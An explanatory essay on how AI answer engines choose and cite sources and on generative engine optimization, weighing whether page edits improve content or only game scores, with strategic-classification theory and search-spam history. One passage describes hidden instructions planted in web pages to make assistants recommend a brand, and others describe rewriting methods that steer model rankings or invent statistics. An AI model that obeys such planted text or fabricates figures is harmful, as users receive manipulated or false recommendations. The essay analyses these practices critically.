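# When improving the sources an AI cites becomes manipulating the AI

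## How answer engines pick their sources and where outsiders can influence them

An answer engine is an AI system that searches the web, reads some of the pages it finds, and writes one answer with citations. Examples include ChatGPT with web search, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. The companies behind them write hardly any of the pages the answers rely on. Manufacturers, newspapers, universities, hobbyists and anonymous account holders write these pages for their own reasons, and any of them may change an answer by changing a page, whether to correct an error or to sell something.

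In the underlying method, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software first fetches documents and a language model then writes from them. This way the model doesn't have to rely only on its training data, which goes out of date, but faults in those documents carry over into the answer.

### One question, from search to answer

Google's guidance for website owners gives the example of someone who asks "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". A language model first turns this into several related searches, a step Google calls query fan-out. The searches might include "best herbicides for lawns", "how to prevent weeds in lawn" and "remove weeds without chemicals". These cover both chemical products and ways to avoid them, though the user mentioned neither, and the model writes them before any page comes up.

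According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically does the same and may send narrower searches after looking at the first results. It can also use the user's rough location and saved memories, so two gardeners with identical weeds may set off different searches. For *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) captured the data that OpenAI's servers sent to the browser in more than 4,000 ChatGPT runs. In three of the four model settings they recorded, ChatGPT never searched for the user's exact words. GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast setting, averaged 1.45 searches per question, while GPT-5.4 Thinking averaged 11.8. When the question was in Chinese, GPT-5.5 Instant searched only in English in about 70% of runs, which leaves a good gardening page in Chinese little chance of being found.

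Next, the engine searches an index of web pages copied by its crawler program, so it can only find pages the crawler could reach. It retrieves candidates that share words with each search or are close to it in meaning. In the runs Jiang and colleagues recorded, GPT-5.5 Instant gathered about 23 main candidates per question and GPT-5.4 Thinking about 74.

A reranker then sorts the candidates and discards most of them. Perplexity does this in stages, according to a description Bratseth quotes on the blog of Vespa, a Perplexity supplier. Quick scoring methods narrow down a large set, then slower, more accurate models rank what is left. The slower models, called cross-encoders, process the search and the page together instead of scoring each alone. For the lawn question, a university's guide, a herbicide maker's product page and a forum thread might all pass the first stage, but perhaps only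 two would pass the last.

Finally, the language model writes an answer from the remaining text, adding links as it goes. For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) repeatedly put 651 questions about US home internet to ChatGPT through OpenAI's interface for developers and logged what came back at each step. ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited 3. It cited 43.8% of the pages that its own search ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked eleventh to twentieth. Part of this gap comes from the order in which the model receives the sources. When Chen and Koudas shuffled the same eight sources, ChatGPT's model cited a given source in 60% of answers if it came first and in 43% if it came last. Gemini's model showed no such effect.

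The measurements mostly suggest that the pages answer engines use overlap little with those that rank well in ordinary Google results. Chen and Koudas found that 93% of the pages Gemini cited, and 97% of those ChatGPT retrieved, were missing from Google's top 50 for the same searches the engines had run. About half of ChatGPT's pages did come from websites that appear in that top 50, so a site's general standing may carry over even when an individual page's ranking does not. Chen and Koudas tested small models through developer interfaces, and the consumer products could behave differently. Rijo (2026), in the trade-press explainer *Explaining GEO*, infers that pages that do well in Google results also tend to do well in answer engines, since Google builds its AI features on its core ranking systems.

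The choice of sources also varies from run to run. Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 Instant each question twenty times, and 44.5% of the pages it retrieved appeared in only one run. Asking an engine a question once therefore reveals little about which pages it tends to cite.

### Retrieved, cited, repeated, believed

Suppose a herbicide maker publishes a page claiming that one spray clears a lawn in a week. An answer engine may retrieve the page, cite it, or repeat its claim, and a gardener who reads the answer may believe the claim. These four outcomes can occur at very different rates, but people who sell or fear influence over AI answers often mistakenly treat evidence for one as evidence for all four.

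Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, writes the first two steps as a product of probabilities:

P(page cited) = P(engine searches) × P(page retrieved, if it searches) × P(page cited, if retrieved)

In one set of tests that Martinez reports, ChatGPT did not search the web in 57.8% of runs. Suppose, for illustration, that an engine searches for 40% of lawn questions, retrieves the herbicide page in 10% of those searches, and cites the page 30% of the time when it retrieves it. The page then appears in 1.2% of answers. A rewrite of the page that doubles the last rate raises this to 2.4%. If the rewrite also halves the chance of retrieval, the figure falls back to 1.2%, but a test that gives the page directly to the model would still show an improvement.

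Repetition is harder to observe than citation. An answer can link to the herbicide page without using anything from it, or take the page's one-week claim and link elsewhere. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) presents a measurement framework that separates the two. It scores a cited page by how early and how often the answer refers to it, how many paragraphs it appears in, and how closely the wording matches. This score measures resemblance, and a lawn guide that repeats common advice will resemble the answer whether or not the model drew on it. Martinez suggests running the question with and without the page and comparing the answers, but few outsiders can do that on a live product.

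A link does not guarantee that the page supports the sentence beside it. Martinez's survey summarises a 2023 test of four early engines by Liu and colleagues, in which about a quarter of citations did not support the statement they accompanied. It also covers a more recent audit of Google's AI Overviews, in which roughly 11% of claims were insufficiently supported.

Only experiments on people can measure whether AI summaries change what readers believe. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 participants mock search pages on debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary stressing benefits, some had one stressing harms, and some had none. Both kinds of summary moved attitudes towards their side by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is modest for one reader but could be considerable across millions. Only the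 summaries stressing harms clearly affected what people intended to do and which policies they supported.

Citations seem to add to this effect, sometimes even when they don't support the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) attached zero, one or five links to a chatbot's answers and found that links raised trust, even when they were chosen at random. Trust was lower when participants checked the links, possibly because checking raised doubts or because people with doubts were more likely to check. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a large US experiment, also found that wrong or invented references raise trust, although participants on average still trusted AI search less than traditional search.

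### What a list shows and an answer leaves out

OpenAI advises users to open a cited source and see whether it supports the answer, but few people appear to do so. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* draws on the browsing records of 900 US adults in March 2025. They clicked a link inside an AI summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits when a summary was present and in 15% when it was not. Some of that gap may come from the type of query, since Google shows summaries more often for long queries and full questions, but the 1% figure doesn't depend on that comparison. Even people who check an answer may not do so independently. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot for *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, and found that those who checked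 facts often went to the same sources Copilot had used.

A traditional results page for the weedy lawn lists the herbicide maker, the university, the retailer and the forum side by side. The gardener can see who published each page, notice that two of them are selling something, and skip down. An answer engine does this sorting for the gardener. *Answer Bubbles* (2026), a comparison of five search systems, describes a shift from search that leaves evaluation to the user to search that selects, combines and cites sources for them. The gardener might get a paragraph recommending a selective weedkiller in spring, with three links, and never see the twenty or so pages that were left out or learn that they included advice on doing without chemicals.

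In *Position*, a paper calling for regulation of this field, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that users have lost "contestability", the ability to understand and challenge how a recommendation came about. They consider the objection that citations already provide it, much as links do in ordinary search, but reply that citations show only the sources that got through the filter, so a reader can dispute a source but not the selection. This seems right, though it is partly a matter of degree. Ordinary search filters too, and in Pew's data most searches of either kind ended without a click on any result. Still, someone who only glances at a list of results sees that there are competing sources.

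An engine passes only a limited number of pages to the model. Wen and colleagues point out that a small improvement in a page's score can lift it over that cutoff, and that the answer may then change abruptly for everyone who asks a similar question, even if the products themselves haven't changed.

### What an outsider can change

An outsider has no access to the reranker or the model, but can still change three things.

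The most obvious thing outsiders can influence is the wording of a page. A herbicide maker can add test results, put the answer to a gardener's question in the first paragraph, or delete an embarrassing caveat. A university can make its lawn guide easier to follow. These edits change the text that the engine compares with its searches and that the model later uses to write its answer.

An outsider can also change where content appears and how often. Wen and colleagues observe that academic researchers mostly study rewriting on a company's own website, whereas commercial providers produce many posts and spread them across outside platforms that engines often cite. Fan-out makes this more effective because separate posts can match separate searches, such as one on herbicides and another on prevention. The easiest places to post are sites with user-generated content (UGC), such as forums, wikis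 and self-publishing platforms, where ordinary account holders can publish or edit pages. In Pew's data, Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit were the three most cited sites in Google's AI summaries and together made up 15% of listed sources. Chen and Koudas found that engines differ considerably in how often they cite Reddit. It supplied 13% of Gemini's citations, while ChatGPT often consulted Reddit threads but seldom cited them.

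Third-party pages probably matter most for brands the model has little information about. Chen and Koudas also studied business software from small vendors, and found that the odds of ChatGPT naming a vendor were about 40 times higher when a third-party page it cited had named that vendor. For the large internet providers, the odds were about 4 times higher. These are associations, and vendors that outsiders write about may simply be better. But they suggest why a new weedkiller brand would want articles on other people's websites more than a well-known brand would.

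Third, outsiders can write text addressed to the language model itself. The model receives its operator's instructions and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and it does not always distinguish between them. Someone can therefore add an instruction to a lawn-care page, in type the same colour as the background, telling any assistant that reads it to recommend a certain brand. This hidden text gives a gardener no useful information. Wen and colleagues cite a case Microsoft reported in 2026, in which companies hid prompts behind "Summarize with AI" links to steer assistants towards recommending those companies.

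All of this concerns pages that an engine fetches when someone asks a question. A model's training data can also shape an answer, without any search. Chen and Koudas found a probable sign of this in ChatGPT. In 46% of its mentions of brands that the question had not named, no cited page named the brand either.

### Generative engine optimization

Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of shaping or placing content so that answer engines retrieve, cite or repeat it. The name imitates search engine optimization (SEO), the older trade of raising a page's position in search results. Pranjal Aggarwal of the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi and five co-authors introduced the term in a paper posted in November 2023. They took 10,000 queries, gave the top five Google results for each to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, rewrote sources in nine ways, and measured how much of the answer each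 source then occupied. As Martinez stresses, the model was given every page in that main experiment, so the paper's much-quoted gains of up to about 40% are gains in share of the answer and don't show whether an engine would have found the page.

Marketers also use the term answer engine optimization, or AEO. Google says the work is still SEO and that many of the special techniques being sold are unnecessary.

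Rijo lists the main buyers and practitioners as brands, search and content agencies, and public relations teams. Firms such as Profound and AirOps sell tools that repeatedly ask the engines the same questions and report which pages get cited. Governments, charities and volunteers also try to shape what engines find, though few would use the term. An environment ministry may want gardeners to spray less, a wildlife charity may want them to leave the clover for the bees, and a volunteer may just want the encyclopedia article on dandelions to be correct.

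Wen and colleagues argue that benign and malicious practitioners both want more exposure but accept different constraints. Benign practitioners keep to what is true and checkable, while malicious ones invent statistics or endorsements, or write commands to the machine. This distinction settles the easy cases but helps less with a herbicide maker that pays for twenty accurate articles under other people's names, or a charity whose members all edit the same lawn pages in the same week, with a good source for every edit. One might judge such cases by whether the pages improved, what the people behind them wanted, whether readers can tell who those people are, or whether the contributors are really independent of one another, and these tests may give different answers.

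Rijo notes that, for now, the companies that run the engines make the rules alone. Google tells site owners that producing a page for every variation of a search breaks its spam policy if the main purpose is to manipulate its rankings or AI responses. The herbicide maker, the charity and the gardener had no part in writing that policy, and each might draw the line elsewhere. Which of these influences are legitimate, and who is entitled to decide?

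## The quality test: does the page get better, or only its score?

One possible test is whether a change makes a page better or only makes it score better. A university that adds a missing safety warning to its lawn guide passes, even if it did so to win citations, because the warning helps readers. Repeating "best weedkiller" forty times on a herbicide maker's page fails. Unlike Google's spam policy, this test doesn't depend on purpose, which is part of its appeal because outsiders can rarely establish why someone edited a page.

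Let y be a page's true quality, meaning how accurate and useful it is to a reader. Let x be the features an engine can detect, such as the words, the headings and the number of cited figures, and let f(x) be the score the engine computes from them. (Real engines compute several scores in a row, but one is enough here.) A change to a page is an improvement if it raises y, and it is gaming if it raises f(x) without raising y. An improvement may also raise the score, and the publisher usually hopes it will.

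### Where the distinction comes from

These definitions come from strategic classification, a branch of machine learning theory about people who know they will be judged by a rule and adjust to it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a household correlates with success at school, so an admissions algorithm might use it, and parents might then buy an attic full of unread books. The paper uses "gaming" for methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules" but bring an unintended advantage. It links gaming to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it.

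Their model is a game between two players. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects. Contestant sees the rule and changes his features if acceptance is worth more to him than the effort or expense of changing them. Jury can allow for this in advance. Suppose a school wants households with 100 books, and families would spend up to the price of 50 books on a place. The school can then demand 150. Families that start above 100 will buy the rest, and families that start below won't find it worth the money. The school gets the families it wanted, but many of them now own books they have no use for. As *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) points out, rules that resist gaming this way burden qualified people too. If an answer engine required more cited figures, honest lawn guides would also have to pad.

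The model also leaves out a parent who buys the books and reads them to the child, because Jury wants to recover what Contestant was like before he changed anything. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, account for that parent. In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities, some useful and some not, and the evaluator observes only the resulting features.

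Their main example is a student with a test and homework. Studying raises both marks. Cheating raises only the test mark, and copying answers raises only the homework mark. Say an hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. Cheating is then the fastest way to raise either mark alone. But to match one hour of study, the student would need 40 minutes of cheating plus 40 minutes of copying. Study is the cheaper way to raise both, and a teacher who weights the two marks suitably will get a student who only studies. With two features, the condition is:

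(gain in feature 1 from honest work ÷ gain from its shortcut) + (gain in feature 2 from honest work ÷ gain from its shortcut) ≥ 1

Here the sum is 2/3 + 2/3, or about 1.33. If it falls below 1, no rule that rewards higher marks will get the student to study at all. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if any such rule can induce the desired effort, a simple weighted sum of the features can too.

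### Twelve points each

Suppose an engine adds 3 points for each cited figure on a page. A university spends a summer testing four dandelion treatments on plots and publishes four new figures, the share of dandelions that came back after each treatment. A herbicide maker adds a cited figure to each of four old claims on its product page: 35 years of experience, sales in 12 countries, a range of 9 products, and a factory of 4,000 square metres. The company's figures are all true and linked, but none of them helps a reader control dandelions. Both pages gain 12 points, but y rises only for the university's page.

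To tell them apart, the engine would need evidence of whether a gardener who has read the figure chooses better than the same gardener would have without it, and the page doesn't contain that evidence. The engine could follow each link and check that the source supports the figure, which would catch invented numbers but not the 35 years. It could also check whether the figure is new, but the size of the factory may be new too.

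Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, show that this difficulty is general. They imagine a software company that screens job applicants by their contributions to open-source projects. Rewarding contributions improves the applicants if contributing makes people better programmers, but if good programmers just tend to contribute more, the company gets more contributions without any gain in skill. Records of past applicants could show the same correlation between contributions and skill in both cases. Likewise, careful publishers tend to measure things, so figures and quality may be correlated across the web even if adding a figure to a page doesn't improve it.

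They define the improvement that a rule f brings about as a difference between two averages:

I(f) = E[y after people respond to f] − E[y before]

The rule encourages improvement if I(f) is above zero, and otherwise it encourages gaming. The paper proves that anyone with a dependable method for finding rules that encourage improvement could use it to work out which variables cause which. Observation alone generally can't show this, so any such method must draw on experiments or prior causal knowledge. Good rules are still possible, but an engine can't learn to reward improvement just by studying what good pages look like today.

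An engine could run the experiment by answering some weed questions with the university's four figures and others without them, then comparing the gardeners' results. But it can record clicks and follow-up questions, not what happens to the lawns. *Gaming Helps!* suggests an easier way to learn which features actually affect quality, which is to publish a rule and study how people respond, though someone still has to measure quality afterwards.

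Kleinberg and Raghavan's result suggests another approach: rewarding a second feature that honest work also raises. Suppose the engine counts mentions of a page's figures on unrelated websites. A day of field trials yields 2 figures and 2 mentions, a day of padding yields 3 figures, and a day of buying mentions yields 3 mentions. As in the classroom example, matching one day of trials by padding and buying mentions would take 2/3 + 2/3, or about 1.33 days, so the right weights would make field trials the best use of a publisher's time. But a language model might pad a page with 30 figures a day. Matching the trials would then take only 2/30 + 2/3, or about 0.73 days, and no weighting of figures and mentions would make the trials worthwhile, even though buying mentions is as slow as before.

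This analysis assumes that the evaluator knows what each kind of effort produces and that publishers know the evaluator's rule. But publishers mostly guess at how ChatGPT chooses its sources. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the theory to people who may not understand the rule or what causes quality, which is closer to publishers' position.

### What rewriting does to a page and its score

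The advice to add statistics goes back to *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023), the paper that named the field. Five of its nine rewriting methods changed the style, for example by making the text more fluent or more authoritative. The other four added keywords from the question, citations, quotations or statistics. The main score was a source's share of the answer's words, with more weight for words near the top.

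An unedited source scored 19.3 out of 100, about what one would expect with five sources per question. Adding quotations raised the score to 27.2, statistics to 25.2, better fluency to 24.7 and citations to 24.6, while keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7. These scores all measure f(x). Aggarwal and colleagues didn't check whether the pages had become more accurate or useful, and their own examples give reason to doubt it. One rewrite of a page about robots in the workforce added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade" without a source, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. They use such examples to show that visibility can rise without substantial new information. By the definitions above, this comes close to gaming, and if the 70% figure is wrong, y has fallen.

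They also tried rewriting all five sources at once. Adding citations raised the visibility of the source Google had ranked fifth by 115% and lowered that of the first-ranked source by 30%. They welcomed this as a chance for small publishers, and perhaps it is. But the sources' shares of an answer always add up to 100%, so readers benefit from the shift only if the fifth-ranked page deserved a larger share.

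Later tests have found weaker results for these methods. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested rewriting on more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents, covering retail products, video games, books, web questions, news and debates. It measured how early an answer cited the page. With GPT-4o mini, only three combinations of method and subject gave a statistically significant gain, all of them in product recommendation. Adding statistics moved a page down by half a place on web questions and by 0.8 of a place on debates. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no method gave a significant gain, and rewriting usually moved retail products down. Putting an unedited page first in the model's input helped far more, lifting a retail product by 2.8 places on GPT-4o mini, against 0.4 for the best rewrite. As more sellers adopted the same method, the gain for each of them shrank towards zero.

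The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because an answer can devote more words to a page without citing it earlier. Still, Martinez rejects "GEO increases visibility by 40%" as a general claim because the figure is a maximum on one metric in one configuration. Gains on live engines are also hard to establish. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) reports that confidence intervals for a website's share of citations are commonly 5 to 7 percentage points wide, so a change of that size may be noise.

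Both experiments left out the search. Chen and Koudas studied engines in operation, collecting 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days. They mainly compared pages within the same website. Across websites, pages with a block of frequently asked questions had 18.1% more citations. Within a website, they had 3.4% fewer, a difference that was not statistically significant. The most-cited quarter of websites had these blocks on 43% of their pages, compared with 23% for the least-cited quarter. As with the open-source contributions, the apparent benefit of the blocks came from differences between the websites.

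One property that did hold up was how closely a page's title or best paragraph matched the questions. Pages that matched more closely by one standard deviation had 14% to 16% more citations than other pages on the same site. But all page properties together explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations within a website, while the page's record in ChatGPT's own searches explained 32%. These are associations, and they concern citations rather than quality. Adding a paragraph on when to spray improves a lawn guide, while just rewording its title as a question may not, but both changes would make the guide match the questions better.

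The standard recipes do little, but newer methods may still game these systems by rewriting a page repeatedly until its score rises. *Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two open-weight models on Aggarwal's questions. On one model, the best of fifteen single rewriting methods raised a page's share of the answer from 20.0 to 23.4. A model the researchers trained to choose combinations of methods, taking the competing pages into account, raised it to 32.6.

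Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, come close to isolating gaming. They invented 80 brands and put six versions of each brand's product on a public website, one with the original text and five with rewritten text. The specifications were identical, and the prices differed by at most 0.2% from a base price. They gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the addresses and asked for a ranking. A method called CORE, which revises text in response to the rankings it receives, produced the top choice for 66% to 76% of brands, where chance would give 17%. Since the products were the same, an engine that ranked CORE's version first was responding to the text alone.

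The result has two limitations: the engines didn't have to find the pages, and CORE had been tuned using ChatGPT's own rankings. CORE also didn't work on every model. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the text directly, ranked CORE's version last on average and most often chose the original.

Kong and colleagues also used software to check the numbers in the rewritten descriptions against the specifications. It flagged 86 of 400 descriptions for figures that the specifications contradicted or didn't support. These included all 80 descriptions rewritten by adding statistics, apparently because the language model made up figures when it was told to add statistics and had none to add.

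Huang, Cheng and Zeng (2026), in *Responsible Generative Engine Optimization*, agree that most existing methods can lower content quality. They propose rewriting pages to raise their rank while keeping the facts consistent and "reducing perceptions of manipulative intent". Factual consistency is valuable, but seeming less manipulative doesn't show that a page is better. If the new version gives a gardener no more information and is no clearer than the original, the rewriting has improved only the page's score.

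### Headings, translations and one-sided pages

Changes of wording need scrutiny as well as changes of information, because a single edit can be both. *Humanity's Last Choice* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes this overlap, although its classification of GEO edits separates the two. A sentence that sounds more confident may also make a stronger factual claim, as when "may reduce dandelions" becomes "eliminates dandelions".

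Changing only the wording of a page can improve it. Clearer headings add no facts, but they help a gardener find the part about spring treatment in seconds, so the page gets better. It is still an improvement if the score rises too. Defences that researchers train to demote rewritten pages would get this case wrong if they penalised all rewriting. However, few people open the pages behind an answer, so the headings may help only the engine. In that case, they improve the page indirectly if they lead the model to pick out the right passage, and otherwise they help no one.

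A translation is harder to classify. Suppose a Chinese botanical garden publishes an English translation of its excellent lawn guide. If no English page covers the same material, the translation helps English-speaking gardeners and improves the set of available pages, even though the guide contains nothing new. (An unchecked machine translation into forty languages could easily make the set worse.) Now suppose the garden instead wants to reach Chinese readers, because an engine has been searching in English even when they ask in Chinese. They could already read the original, so for them the translation raises only f(x), which makes it gaming under the definition. Yet the engine had been underrating the guide and now rates it more fairly.

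This exposes a weakness in the definition, which depends on whether the score rose without the quality but not on where the score stood before. A university that converts its guide from a scanned image to plain text, purely so that crawlers can read it, is in the same position. It seems wrong to group either of them with the herbicide maker and its factory. A better test would count as gaming only changes that push a page's score further above what its quality warrants. That would be fairer but harder to apply, because the engine would have to know the level of y as well as the direction of the change.

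The most awkward case is a page that is true but one-sided. For example, a herbicide maker might add five sound studies showing that its spray kills dandelions, but omit two equally sound studies on harm to bees. Every sentence is accurate, and the page contains more evidence than before. So y hasn't fallen if it means the accuracy of the statements, but it may have if it means how well a reader can decide whether to spray. That depends largely on what else the reader sees. Beside a wildlife charity's page about bees, the maker's page could usefully present one side of the argument, but an engine that passes only a few pages to the model may leave the charity's out.

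The engines don't reliably correct for this. Sourirajan and colleagues tested a rewrite that made a page present a more balanced view. It lowered the page's share of the answer from 20.0 to 19.4 on one model and raised it from 20.2 to 21.0 on the other. A publisher who adds the bee studies therefore can't count on getting a larger share.

### When people disagree about quality

All of this assumes that y exists. A gardener who wants a bowling green and a gardener who keeps bees will want different pages about whether to remove clover from a lawn. No experiment will show which page is better, because the gardeners disagree about what a lawn is for. The same problem arises, with more at stake, for questions about abortion or immigration. If the engine's operator settles the matter by choosing y, gaming means whatever the operator would rather people didn't do. Miller and colleagues acknowledge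 that "good" and "bad" in this literature usually mean good or bad for the operator. They also cite work by Burrell and others, who argue that people can have a legitimate claim to influence a rule used to judge them, whether or not their influence counts as gaming.

The best reply is that such readers seldom disagree about everything. An invented statistic or a study that doesn't show what the page claims harms both gardeners. Both gain from a checkable figure for the spray's effect on bees, though they will weigh it differently. So the test doesn't need a single agreed y. It can count an edit as an improvement if it would leave readers on every side better informed by their own standards, and as gaming if it raises the score above what any side thinks the page deserves. The test doesn't settle edits that only some readers would welcome.

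This reply seems right, but it narrows the test considerably. The unsupported 70% and the made-up product statistics still fail, and the field trials still pass. The test no longer covers emphasis and selection, which a careful advocate would mainly rely on. It also applies to only one page at a time. Each of the herbicide maker's twenty paid articles may pass, and any objection to the twenty together has to rest on something other than the quality of the pages.

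## The purpose test: what two decades of search spam rules show

Someone could object to the herbicide maker's twenty paid articles, even if all are accurate, solely because the company published them to sway an engine rather than to inform gardeners. Search companies have made much the same objection for over twenty years in their rules against search spam, meaning techniques for making a page more prominent than its value warrants. Those rules provide a long record of how a purpose test works in practice.

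### A definition in two parts

*Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) defines spamming as deliberate human action meant to gain an "unjustifiably favorable relevance or importance" for a page, considering its "true value". Relevance is how well the text matches a search, and importance is general popularity, which engines often infer from links. By this definition, a gardening club whose page repeats "dandelion" in every line because nobody edited it isn't spamming, even if the page ranks too high, since the repetition wasn't a deliberate attempt to raise its rank. A university that works hard to raise the rank of an excellent guide that few people can find isn't spamming either, because the guide's value justifies a higher rank.

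Later on the same page, they define spam slightly differently, as any action intended to boost a page's ranking "without improving the true value of a page". This test depends on whether the page's value rose, regardless of its earlier ranking. The two definitions disagree about the university that converts a scanned lawn guide to text only so that crawlers can read it. The first doesn't count this as spam, because the guide deserved a better ranking, but the second does, because the conversion didn't improve the guide's value.

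Practitioners noticed this early. In April 2004, when a version of the paper was already circulating, the trade blog Search Engine Roundtable asked in *Web Spam (spamdexing) Taxonomy* whether removing session IDs (codes in a web address that track a visit) or adding a keyword to a page's title would be spam. Read literally, the second version covers both, though either change might just help a search engine judge the page correctly.

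Other definitions of spam were in use at the time. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina mention one that counts any change made solely because search engines exist, which is a strict test based purely on purpose. Some search consultants counted only attempts to rank for searches unrelated to a page's topic, which left them free to manufacture links and call the work "ethical". This disagreement also made spam hard to count. In three samples from 2002 and 2003, researchers who inspected pages or sites by hand labelled between 6.9% and 18% of them spam, and Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina list differing personal definitions among the possible reasons for the range.

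### How a link farm works

The technique that most worried search engines was the link farm, a set of pages that exist to link to another page. It exploits PageRank, the method Google's founders and two colleagues described in 1998. A page scores highly if other high-scoring pages link to it. One can picture a reader who follows a random link with probability c, usually set at 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a random page among the N pages on the web. A page's score is the share of time this reader spends there:

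PR(p) = (1 − c)/N + c × (sum, over every page q that links to p, of PR(q) ÷ number of links on q)

A page that nobody links to gets only the first term, 0.15/N.

Now suppose the herbicide maker sets up k helper pages. Each has a single link, to the product page, and the product page links back to all the helpers and to nothing else. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe this as an optimal structure for raising the target. Let x be the score of the product page and y the score of each helper. If no outside page links to any of them, then:

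y = (1 − c)/N + cx/k

x = (1 − c)/N + cky

Substituting the first equation into the second gives x = (1 − c)/N + ck(1 − c)/N + c²x, so x(1 − c²) = (1 − c)(1 + ck)/N. Dividing both sides by 1 − c², which equals (1 − c)(1 + c), leaves:

x = (1 + ck) / ((1 + c)N)

With c = 0.85 and 100 helpers, the product page scores about 46.5/N, or 310 times as much as a page with no incoming links. If the product page didn't link back to the helpers, it would score only 12.9/N. Each further helper adds 0.46/N, so the main limit is the price of setting up pages, which had already fallen sharply by 2005.

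The farm's 101 pages have a total score of 101/N, the same as 101 average pages, but nearly half of it sits on one page. If the maker also slips a link to the product page into a blog's comments, the score that link passes on counts about 3.6 times because it keeps circulating inside the farm.

This seems to have worked. In the 2003 sample, almost 20% of the sites in the second-highest band of PageRank were spam.

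Nothing in the derivation depends on motive. A university whose 100 department pages link only to its home page, which links back to them, gets exactly the same score. The difference is that the departments' pages have some other reason to exist, and an engine that looks only at links can't detect it. (TrustRank, a later method, gets around this by starting from sites that people have vetted.)

### What Google forbids, and why it so often mentions purpose

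Google's current policies define spam as techniques used to "deceive users or manipulate our Search systems into featuring content prominently". Many of the individual rules also depend on purpose. Hidden text is a violation if someone places it "solely" to manipulate search engines, but hidden text that helps people who use screen readers is allowed. Link spam means links created "primarily" to manipulate rankings.

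The clearest example is scaled content abuse, which Google defines as generating many pages for "the primary purpose of manipulating search rankings and not helping users". The older rule concerned automatically generated text, according to *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (Rijo, 2026). Language models made that test unworkable because they made fluent text easy to produce, and light editing could disguise where it came from. In March 2024 Google replaced the rule with one that applies however people produce the pages, a change Rijo describes as a move "from method to intent".

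A case from a few months earlier suggests what Google had in mind. The marketer Jake Ward described taking the list of pages on Exceljet, a site of spreadsheet tutorials, and using AI to publish about 1,800 articles on the same topics for a startup called Causal. He claimed 3.6 million visits. Causal's traffic then fell from about 610,000 visits in early October 2023 to 190,000 by mid-December. Ward called the project an "SEO heist", which left little doubt about its purpose, but few publishers reveal their purpose so openly.

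When a publisher doesn't admit why it posted a page, Google infers the purpose from evidence. Its site reputation policy covers third-party content that appears on a site "mainly because of" the ranking that site has already earned. Google says its reviewers consider whether the design and quality match the rest of the site, who takes responsibility for the text, and whether copies appear elsewhere, and that no single factor is decisive. In one of its examples, a business publication hosts an unsigned article with links to a marketplace for CBD oil. The text duplicates the marketplace's own, and no menu on the site leads to the article. Google would probably act against it, though it treats such pages differently in Europe. In another example, a news site hires a freelancer to interview celebrity chefs and adds affiliate links to grocery stores, which Google would probably allow.

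Both publications hope to make money from the links. They differ mostly in quality and openness, though one of the clues bears directly on purpose, because a page that a site's own readers can't reach is presumably meant for someone else.

Google treats buying links to improve rankings as link spam, along with sending a blogger a free product in exchange for a post that includes a link. But it accepts paid links if the page's code marks them as "nofollow" or "sponsored", which stops them from passing on ranking credit. An advertiser who still wants the link presumably wants the visitors. Because the marking removes the ranking benefit, nobody has to prove why the advertiser bought the link.

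### Generative answers and "inauthentic" mentions

Until May 2026, Google defined spam as deceiving users or manipulating its systems into "ranking content highly". Schwartz, in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*, compares that definition with the new one, which adds attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search. Google says in *Latest documentation updates* that it made the change to clarify that the policies apply to all of Search. PPC Land (2026) notes that the change added no new rules. The definition of scaled content abuse still refers only to search rankings, although Google's guide for site owners, published the same day, also applies it to pages aimed at AI responses.

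In that guide, Google suggests that publishers who are unsure about a decision ask a single question about quality: "Is this content that my visitors would find satisfying?" It also tells them they don't need to write in a special way for AI systems, because these can understand synonyms and general meaning.

Google's guidance on paid or planted mentions is oddly mild. It says that seeking "inauthentic" mentions across the web "isn't as helpful as it might seem", because its ranking systems favour good content and other systems block spam. This is a prediction about what works rather than a ban, and Google doesn't explain what makes a mention inauthentic. Suppose the herbicide maker sends free samples to thirty lawn bloggers, and ten of them praise the product without linking to it. The rule on links doesn't apply. The general ban on manipulation might, depending on what "manipulate" means.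 In July Google also added a guideline against undisclosed incentivized reviews to its instructions for review snippets, the star ratings that can appear beside a result, but a blogger's passing recommendation may not count as a review.

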